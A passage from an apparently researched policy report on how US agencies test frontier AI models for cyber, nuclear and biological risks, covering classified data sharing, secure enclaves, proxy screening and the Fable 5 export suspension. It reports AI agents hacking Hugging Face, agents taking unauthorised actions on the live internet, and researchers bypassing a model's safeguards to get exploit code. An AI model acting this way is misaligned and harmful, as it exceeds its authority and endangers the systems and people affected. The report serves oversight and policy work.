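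The bill also provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out. The *Review* called the duty to supply information, which is backed by fines, a "de facto regulatory scheme". An earlier proposal, the now-defunct Department of Energy AI Act of 2024, would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. But that money was for developing AI at the department as well as evaluating AI's risks.

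The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has made little progress. As of June 2026, the Senate had taken no formal action on it since referring it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In September, after AI agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and Trump dismissed the need for new rules.

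As of early December 2026, the Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Even among lawmakers who want more federal testing, the Energy Department has a strong rival in the Commerce Department. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced their Frontier Act in July 2026, which provides for an under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). One negotiator, Ted Cruz, chairs the committee where the Hawley–Blumenthal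 bill is pending.

A narrower House bill fits the department better. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, proposed the ATOMIC Act in July 2026. It would have the national laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks, such as whether a model can generate sensitive nuclear information or bypass its safeguards. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reported that it would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. They would have to provide secure access and technical information, with protections for trade secrets. The bill would restore by law much of the nuclear assignment that Trump cancelled, and it would place a duty on companies that was not in Biden's memorandum.

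### Testing AI while promoting it

The Energy Department also leads the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade by using AI. The programme had 297 projects by the end of its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The same set of October announcements included $159 million in new awards, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

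The programme relies on the companies whose models the department would test. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, the same five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed more than $800 million in support by July 2026. Officials who depend on these companies might hesitate to publish a bad result about one of them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has also said that the government needs to make sure AI companies are "free to move fast", which a neutral tester wouldn't usually say.

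The government has had this problem before. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of the department's predecessors, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought that promoting the industry was weakening the commission's safety regulation, and in 1974 Congress split the commission and gave that regulation to a separate agency.

Supporters of the department can answer that different officials are responsible for Genesis and for testing AI for nuclear risks. The under secretary for science has been the public face of Genesis, while NNSA has its own administrator. But NNSA also uses AI under Genesis, so the separation is incomplete. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it had developed with AI much faster and more cheaply than usual. Still, NNSA has nothing to gain from a partner's chatbot spreading weapons secrets, so its interests as a user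 and a tester of AI mostly agree on nuclear risk.

Funding research and testing AI models could become conflicting roles for the department in biology. It is investing more than $500 million over five years in research on cells, and has agreed with the National Institutes of Health and Biohub, a research organisation, to build open data for AI models of how cells behave, according to Executive Gov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*. Better biological data could help medical researchers and, in some cases, people who want to cause harm. If the department also led biological testing, it might have to decide that a model had become dangerous partly because of data the department had funded.

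Moving the tests to Commerce would not remove the conflict. On 4 August 2026, Commerce's NIST announced that it too had joined the Genesis Mission, through an agreement with Energy's Office of Science. The agreement covers areas such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials. NIST will contribute two AI projects, one for manufacturing and one for defending critical infrastructure from cyberattack. The manufacturing project begins with drones and aims to raise production capacity tenfold in two years.

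The announcement does not mention tests of frontier models. The two departments' 2024 agreement was much more relevant to testing. It let Energy and its laboratories lend their expertise to CAISI and provided for joint work on how AI models could affect public safety, including energy security, according to Bennet (2026), in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*. Energy and Commerce are still cooperating in this field, but their newest agreement is about using AI.

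### Contractors and spies

Contractors run 16 of the 17 national laboratories. Some are companies and others are partnerships that include universities, so a company or university with its own interest in AI could manage the scientists who test a competitor's or a customer's model. Federal rules reduce this risk by requiring the contractor-run laboratories, as federally funded research and development centers, to work in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and generally not compete with private firms. The laboratories have also handled other companies' confidential information for decades. Scientists will still remember what they learned about a model's internals, though, and some will later take jobs at AI companies, which is also a problem for CAISI and NSA.

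Espionage is a bigger concern. Classified weapons systems run on networks with no internet connection, but much of the laboratories' other work does not. CSIS warned that if commercial AI development shares these less protected systems, a hacker looking for a company's trade secrets could also obtain information related to nuclear weapons. Adding partners also gives hackers more targets. Chinese hackers have already used stolen passwords for software services and compromised cloud accounts to take sensitive data, and they could steal from a poorly defended partner without breaching a laboratory.

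Officials might also mistake a theft meant as commercial spying for an attempt to scout nuclear systems, and retaliate much more strongly than they otherwise would. CSIS argued that the risk of such retaliation may deter some attackers. CSIS also saw benefits in keeping AI close to the laboratories, where the technology could help detect intrusions or find faults in ageing warheads.

Most of these warnings concern joint research, in which data moves back and forth for years. A test can be much more contained, because a company can send a copy of its model to a secure site and the laboratory need only send back a report that someone has checked for secrets, as NNSA did with its list of indicators. But if the secretary requested everything the Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows, one department would hold the weights, code and training data of many of the world's most advanced AI models, and a single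 intrusion could expose several companies. The secretary could reduce that danger by requesting only what a particular test requires and by testing some models on the developers' own computers.

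## How secret knowledge can be shared between agencies and developers

Whichever agency leads, it will need secrets that belong to other agencies and to AI companies. The rules that protect those secrets also make it hard to combine them in one test.

### Why a security clearance is not enough

The United States has two systems for keeping information secret. Most military and intelligence secrets are *national security information*, which officials classify because they judge that disclosing it would do harm. *Restricted Data*, which covers nuclear weapons, falls under the Atomic Energy Act instead. Both systems use the levels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

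To see a secret, a person must have both a clearance at the right level and a *need to know*, meaning that their job requires that particular information. An NSA analyst who studies Chinese hackers may have a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to read a colleague's file on Iran.

Suppose a CAISI employee with a Top Secret clearance asks to see NNSA's nuclear test. The Energy Department requires its own "Q" clearance for most Restricted Data. Even with one, the employee would have to show a "need to know" by persuading NNSA that CAISI's work requires seeing the questions, and NNSA could reasonably reply that the score is enough. A weapons designer who asked NSA for the intelligence behind its cyber test might get the same answer. Need to know is especially hard for evaluators to prove, because they often can't say which secret matters until they have seen it.

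The law defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on the production of the material that fuels them, except what the government has declassified. Many people read this to mean that such information is "born classified", whoever produces it. On this reading, a chatbot's answer could be Restricted Data even if the model worked it out from public sources. A CAISI evaluator who gets a surprisingly good answer about a weapon might then have a nuclear secret on an ordinary office computer. The government has tested its power to suppress "born classified" information in court only once, with an inconclusive result.

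An evaluator may not decide alone whether a model's answer contains Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Overview of RD and FRD* (2010), only a person the agency has trained and appointed for the purpose may review a document that might contain it. A model can produce thousands of answers in an afternoon, so the review could easily take longer than the test.

### What developers are protecting

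A developer's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no case in which a developer had given an outside evaluator a readable copy of frontier weights just to keep the evaluator's test secret.

Developers prefer evaluators to send their questions to a model on the company's own servers, but the company can then read the questions. Sending classified questions would be an unauthorised disclosure unless the government had approved the company's staff and servers to handle secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined points out in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that either the company or the evaluator normally has to take a risk.

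Agencies can test open-weight models without revealing their questions to the developer. NSA can download Kimi K3, run it on a secret network and ask it anything without its Chinese developer knowing. Classified testing is therefore easiest for models that the U.S. government can't recall or fix, and hardest for unreleased American models, whose release a warning could still change.

### Lending people and forming joint teams

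The simplest way for an agency to share expertise is to lend its staff, and CAISI already lets evaluators from other agencies take part in its tests. For example, an NSA analyst who spent a year at CAISI could read the log of a simulated attack and tell colleagues which step to examine more closely, without explaining why.

CAISI would get the analyst's judgment but couldn't check the reasons for it. The advice could also reveal some of the secret knowledge, since colleagues might notice that the analyst always asks for more tests of the same technique. NSA would lose a specialist for a year, and the analyst's knowledge would go out of date without access to new intelligence.

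A joint team in a secure facility can discuss the evidence itself, provided everyone has the right clearances and a need to know. A CAISI tester can object that the model failed only because it ran out of time, and a weapons scientist can explain why an impressive answer was wrong. This is probably the best way to reach an accurate judgment. But clearances take time, and the developer's engineers can't join without them. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, who generally can't get clearances. The team also can't share its findings with outsiders until someone approves a version for them.

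### Moving the model to the secret data

An agency can put a copy of the model on a classified network, as NNSA did with Claude, instead of taking secret questions to the company. The agency can then use real secrets in its questions and repeat the test as often as it likes.

The developer gives up a lot of control, because it can't easily see who uses the agency's copy of its model or for what. The agency may also get a less capable system than customers use, because commercial models often rely on search tools and other software that the company runs separately. If the copy lacks these tools, the test could underestimate the danger. The copy would also become outdated when the developer updated the public version.

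NNSA might want to further train a copy of a developer's model on Restricted Data to see how much it could help a country that already had some nuclear secrets. The new weights could then contain that data, so NNSA probably couldn't return them to the developer.

In the annual defence law, Congress required the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set standards for the secure computing environments in which spy agencies test models before acquiring them (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). With common standards, a developer might not have to prepare its model separately for each agency. But the provision doesn't apply outside the intelligence community, so NNSA could set different requirements. It also concerns models that agencies want to use, and doesn't require anyone to test for public danger. The joint model exchanges that Trump ordered in June could connect more of these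 agencies, though they are also meant for government use.

### Reporting only a score or a summary

An agency can also keep the whole test secret and share only the score. A score reveals very little, so sharing it is easy to approve, but a developer that learns its model is over the threshold can't tell whether to add a filter, retrain the model or delay the release. If the developer can get a score for each new version, it may learn how to lower the score without making the model much safer, so the agency would have to limit the number of attempts.

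A *sanitised* summary, with the secrets removed, can include more detail, for example that the model is good at planning an attack but poor at finding new flaws. NNSA's list of warning signs for nuclear conversations gave Anthropic enough detail to build a safeguard. Writing such a summary takes skill, because the details most useful to the developer are often useful to an attacker too.

Tests of Anthropic's Mythos show how much detail can get lost when secret findings are passed on. The company worked with intelligence agencies to try the model on highly sensitive government computer systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the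 NSA. An unnamed official later said Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time.

Finding a weakness is much less alarming than breaking in. NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders couldn't tell which account was right. An evaluator at another agency who hadn't taken part might not have known either. One approved sentence saying whether Mythos had gained access would have helped, though officials may have worried that it would encourage attacks on the same systems.

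### Screening models with an unclassified test

An unclassified proxy test could reduce the number of classified tests that agencies run. A team with the right clearances first gives both tests to the same models and compares the results. If the results agree closely enough, CAISI can screen most models with the proxy, and agencies need the classified test only for those that look worrying.

The following example is invented. Agencies have to screen 100 versions of AI models, of which 10 would exceed the classified threshold. Nobody knows which 10. Let *s* be the share of these dangerous versions that the proxy flags, and *f* the share of the other 90 that it flags by mistake. If every flagged version goes on to the classified test, and that test is always right, then

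classified tests needed = 10*s* + 90*f*

dangerous versions that pass = 10(1 − *s*)

Both numbers depend on the proxy score at which the agencies start to worry:

| Score needed to flag a version | Dangerous versions flagged | False alarms | Classified tests needed | Dangerous versions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 11 | 4 |
| Medium | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 26 | 2 |
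| Low | 9 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 54 | 1 |

With the medium setting, the agencies avoid 74 classified tests, but two dangerous versions pass. More than two-thirds of the tests they do run turn out to be on versions below the threshold. The low setting catches one more dangerous version but requires 28 more classified tests. The extra tests may be worthwhile if the danger is a nuclear weapon, but not if it is a modest improvement in hacking.

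Real agencies wouldn't know these rates in advance. False alarms come to light in the classified test, but misses don't, because nobody gives the secret test to a version that the proxy has cleared. The agencies could check a random sample of the cleared versions. With the medium setting, there are 74 of them, including two dangerous ones. The chance that a random sample of 10 would contain neither is

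(64 × 63) ÷ (74 × 73) ≈ 75%

So a clean sample would be weak evidence that the proxy works. The agencies could measure the proxy properly by giving all 100 versions both tests, but only 10 of them would be dangerous. If the proxy missed two of those 10, its long-run miss rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%.

The miss rate can also rise over time if a developer trains its models on similar tasks, or if a new model is dangerous in a way the proxy doesn't cover. Hiding the questions helps with the first problem, but it doesn't show that a model's answers predict anything about a secret danger.

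The comparison between the classified test and its proxy may have to stay secret. If the government announced that one harmless chemistry task predicted the classified result almost perfectly, it would tell weapons makers which step is difficult. CAISI's staff might therefore have to use a proxy without knowing how often it fails.

### Testing without revealing either secret

In March 2026, CAISI agreed to study a more technical solution with OpenMined, whose software lets organisations compute with each other's data without seeing it. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one reason a test or model might have to stay confidential. The uses it mentions are more ordinary, such as measuring whether AI makes workers more productive, and it doesn't mention any classified test.

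The method relies on a *secure enclave*, a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts the data in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, using secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. The developer and the evaluator each check that this fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. If it does, the developer uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the questions, and each approves the other's code. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results they agreed on and shuts down.

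Code can contain trade secrets too. Either side may hide parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave.

An early trial in 2024 used only public material to test a procedure that lets a developer and an evaluator keep their material private from each other. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reported that Anthropic had supplied a model, that the UK institute had supplied biology questions, and that the evaluation took less than two hours. It called this a successful demonstration for frontier models. OpenMined later explained that the model was GPT-2, which was years old, and that the questions came from an open dataset. According to Trask and colleagues, the sample had five rows. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*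 still considered such methods too inefficient for frontier models.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believed was the first test with real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, tested it on unpublished prompts about dangers including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. The encryption slows this kind of computing by less than 5%, according to earlier work cited in the paper.

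The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the chip's fingerprint. The test used a single Nvidia H100 chip, but the largest models will need many securely connected chips. Most of the delay came from legal agreements and code review, which faster chips won't speed up.

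NSA might be hard to persuade because it would have to put classified questions on a company's computer, and it knows better than most organisations how supposedly secure computers fail. The enclave may be more useful inside a government building, where the questions are already safe and the encryption can protect the company's model. The developer could then verify that the copy of its model would run only the agreed test, which would address the fear that NSA might also use the model for spying. NSA would still need a way to tell the developer what went wrong.

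### Following one model through three agencies

The developer of Heron, a hypothetical American model, plans to release it in two months. The developer has an agreement with CAISI and gives it access to a version with fewer safeguards. CAISI sends unclassified questions to the company's servers and gets back Heron's answers. It notices that Heron is unusually good at writing exploits and that one answer about nuclear engineering seems oddly specific.

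CAISI can easily send the exploit results to NSA, since unclassified information can move onto a secret network. NSA's analysts compare them with what foreign hackers can already do. If the developer joins the voluntary programme, NSA also runs its classified benchmark, and the director decides whether Heron is covered. Only that decision may come back. The process stalls if the developer doesn't volunteer, or if CAISI's agreement doesn't let NSA use the model. It can also stall afterwards, because NSA doesn't have to explain its decision to CAISI.

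The nuclear answer is harder to send. CAISI's staff should stop circulating it until a trained reviewer has decided whether it contains Restricted Data. If it does, they may have to remove it from their computers and leave it out of their own report. NNSA will probably want to test Heron further, so the developer has to send a copy of the model to a classified system, which may require a new contract. NNSA's scientists might conclude that Heron could save a weapons programme some time. That conclusion would also be secret, and someone would have to write a version the developer could read.

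Even starting the nuclear test could take a while, because NNSA is no longer under a public order to test models. It also no longer has to send CAISI its results within 30 days. The developer might end up with a detailed report from CAISI, a one-word decision from NSA and a vague warning from NNSA. Without knowing which of Heron's answers caused the concern, the developer might block too little, or block so much that Heron refuses to help nuclear engineering students. It might also release the model on schedule anyway, since the testing is voluntary.

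Some of this delay is avoidable. CAISI could have a Restricted Data reviewer on call before testing begins, and each developer could name someone with a security clearance to receive secret findings. The agencies could also agree in advance on who speaks to the developer.

Findings can be delayed for reasons other than secrecy. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's executive order, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. Its reports on two Chinese models came out in July, so the halt was either temporary or incomplete.

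### What the agencies have published together

On 16 October 2026, CAISI, NSA and CISA published joint practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. Members of a NIST consortium group that works on monitoring and containing agents gave feedback, ExecutiveGov reported. The agencies also built on a May workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

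The practices were meant to help organisations prepare for, respond to and report such incidents. They also carry out part of Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for the government to include AI in its existing incident response methods. The National Law Review explained that the agencies' agreed definition of an AI "control incident" treats the AI system as the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target.

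This is good evidence that CAISI and NSA can produce a public document together. CISA, NSA and agencies in four allied countries produced earlier guidance on adopting AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The announcement didn't list NIST as a contributor.

General advice to companies is weak evidence that the agencies can share secrets, because giving it doesn't require NSA to tell CAISI what foreign hackers can do, or NNSA to explain how a weapon works. A joint public finding about a particular American model would be more convincing, because the agencies would have to agree on how to interpret the secret evidence and how much of it to reveal.

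The voluntary incident reports may help with that, because CAISI and NSA's centre would start with the same facts from the developer. MeriTalk reported that NIST also plans to study what technical evidence organisations need to share after AI incidents.

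## Which risks and which models are covered

The June 2026 executive order set up tests for only one risk, cyberattacks, and developers can decline to take part. Agencies may test for more than the order requires, and some do. This narrows the gaps in coverage, but outsiders can't tell by how much because much of the testing is secret.

### Dangers other than cyberattack

No agency has a public assignment to test for biological, chemical or nuclear danger, but the TRAINS Taskforce and CAISI's agreements with developers allow such tests. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI no longer publishes its research, so a lack of recent reports is weak evidence that testing has stopped.

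There is some public evidence for each danger. The evidence on AI agents acting without instructions comes from the UK institute, which found that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

| Danger | Public evidence of testing | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 measured how often and how fully the model answered sensitive questions | Whether the answers were correct, and whether they would help a skilled attacker |
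| Chemical | Scale AI tested about 30 models on a benchmark it built with CAISI | Whether any agency runs a classified test |
| Nuclear | NNSA tested two Claude models in 2024 and helped Anthropic build a classifier in 2025 | Whether NNSA has tested newer models, or any from other companies |
| Agents acting without instructions | The UK institute reported its results in August 2026 | Whether CAISI or NSA runs similar tests |

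The nuclear evidence is the oldest and involves only one developer. NNSA may have done much more since then in secret. But without a public assignment, it could drop the work if it ran short of staff, and nobody outside the government would know.

Anthropic has since given the government another way to test for these dangers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promised early access to any of its models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Those areas presumably include biology and nuclear weapons, but the promise covers only Anthropic's models.

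### Models outside the August framework

The White House's voluntary framework applies only to closed models. It explicitly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the things outsiders didn't know.

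The table shows what press accounts suggest about each kind of model, and how else an agency might test it.

| Kind of model | Does the framework cover it? | Other ways to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American model before release | Yes, if NSA's director designates it and the developer takes part | An agreement with CAISI |
| American open-weight model | No | An agreement with CAISI before release; downloading it afterwards |
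| Chinese open-weight model | No | Downloading it after release |
| Closed foreign model | Unclear, and only if the developer volunteers | Using the public version |
| Model used only inside a company | Probably not, because officials prefer models close to release | An agreement with CAISI, if the developer offers the model |
| Updated version of a released model | Unclear | Using the public version |
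| Less advanced closed model | Probably not | An agreement with CAISI, or using the public version |
| Closed American model whose developer declines | No | Using the public version after release |

Leaving out Chinese models makes some sense because the programme depends on cooperation. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). CAISI still tested Kimi K3, in time to warn people who defend small networks, though too late to influence the model's release.

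Leaving out American open-weight models is harder to justify. A developer can add a filter to a closed model or switch it off, but can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Testing before release is therefore especially useful for open-weight models, and it wouldn't have to restrict them.

The administration wants open models to spread. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said he wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI, and that it was valuable for startups that can't get the most advanced closed systems. Officials also argue that open models let companies and governments use AI without sending sensitive data to a provider. If a review slowed American releases, some of those users might choose a Chinese model that no American agency had tested before release.

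Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Anthropic competes with open models, so it would benefit if they faced the same reviews. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says open models improve security, and Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them. These commercial interests don't show whether either man is right. Officials could start by inviting American developers of open-weight models to join on the same voluntary terms as everyone else.

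Models used only inside a company are a less visible gap in coverage. A developer may use a new model for months to write code or help build the next one, and during that time its staff can put outsiders at risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The government would then at least know which models to ask about.

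In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems during a test for which the company had loosened the model's safeguards. None of the public arrangements required a government tester to examine the model first, though CAISI's agreement with OpenAI could have allowed it. The October guidance from CAISI, NSA and CISA advises companies to assess the risks themselves before such a test.

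Updates can make a released model safer or more dangerous. Agencies would soon have more reviews than they could finish if they treated every change as a new model, but if they tested only the first version, their results could become outdated within weeks. A sensible rule would require a new test when a change could significantly increase what a user can do. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes such a rule.

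### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June order sets no penalty for a model that does badly on a test. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to stop Anthropic from offering two models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Before the release, the U.S. government, the UK institute and private testers helped test Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

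Amazon researchers then found a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

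#### The legal basis

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained that the letter relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials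 feared the models would reach such services, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

It is doubtful that either provision covers what Lutnick did. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export if they didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The second provision concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June.

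According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government might respond that access to Fable gives away the technology. Users never see the model's weights or code, but a foreign company could train a rival model on a large number of Fable's answers. The essay finds this argument unconvincing because the regulations don't treat sharing the finished, machine-readable form of a program with a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

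#### The evidence and the agencies involved

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. Anthropic tested Amazon's findings on other models, and several less capable ones identified the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, blocking Fable denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government does not appear to have published the evidence it used.

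S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing that no interagency review had taken place. Export licence applications normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy Departments, but Kessler said these letters don't need those departments' formal approval. The Defense Department, which includes NSA, therefore had no required role in a decision about foreign military intelligence, though it may still have given informal advice.

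Kessler said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. He wouldn't confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before Lutnick sent the letter.

Anthropic later said CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Even if CAISI held that view, Lutnick could still have thought the remaining risk was too high. Without the assessment, outsiders can't tell whether he followed CAISI's findings or overrode them.

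#### How it ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

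#### What this means for a voluntary programme

Kessler told the hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the June order. Joining is still legally voluntary, but a developer that stays out has to consider that threat. A private request may now be enough to limit a release. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners because the government had asked it to, and the public had to wait until 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

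The government can still intervene over a model whose developer took part in testing, as it did with Fable, which Anthropic released after working with government testers. The August framework might have changed that outcome, but it didn't exist yet.

Export controls also affect some developers much more than others. Anthropic could comply because it controlled access to its models. The Commerce Department can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it has far less power over a Chinese developer. Export controls, the department's strongest tool, therefore work best on closed American models, whose developers already cooperate with the government more than most.

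A common standard for judging safeguard failures would make the next decision easier to predict. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, though developers have an interest in a lenient standard. The standard would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure because other models could do the same things.

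### Voluntary or required testing

The main argument for voluntary testing is speed, which is why Sacks, the White House AI adviser, praised the order's shorter access period. Cairncross said regulation would "strangle" the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. Kessler told the House hearing that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

Delay can harm security as well as business, because defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws. Axios reported that the loss of Mythos 5 had hurt the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. A law requiring tests of every frontier model could cause similar delays if the testers were slow.

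A voluntary programme may also get more help from companies than a mandatory one, since a company that hands over a model only because the law requires it might do the minimum. Anthropic, for example, has offered the government engineers and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research.

Supporters of mandatory testing reply that a voluntary programme can miss the developers who most need checking. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or if the review is too short. A legal duty would address only the first gap, so Congress would still have to decide which models to include and how to give testers enough time.

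Rules can also protect developers. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

Two Democrats and two Republicans had already sent Lutnick 12 questions about the suspension (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the models, whether rival models could do the same things and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. A good law would settle most of these questions before a dispute began.

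Cairncross's objection is persuasive against a law that specifies the tests in detail, but weaker against one that requires developers to submit their models and lets the testers update the tests. The June suspension weakens the claim that a voluntary system avoids delay, because Anthropic lost both models with almost no warning. Mandatory testing seems better for closed American models, provided the law sets a deadline for the testers and gives developers a way to appeal. It would do much less about foreign open-weight models, which people can download from abroad.

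For now, the administration is relying partly on companies to check themselves. Independent committees will review six companies' compliance with the September White House accord and are due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Arnold & Porter noted that such promises can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

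### Bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would cover more risks than the executive order. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a model that helps develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

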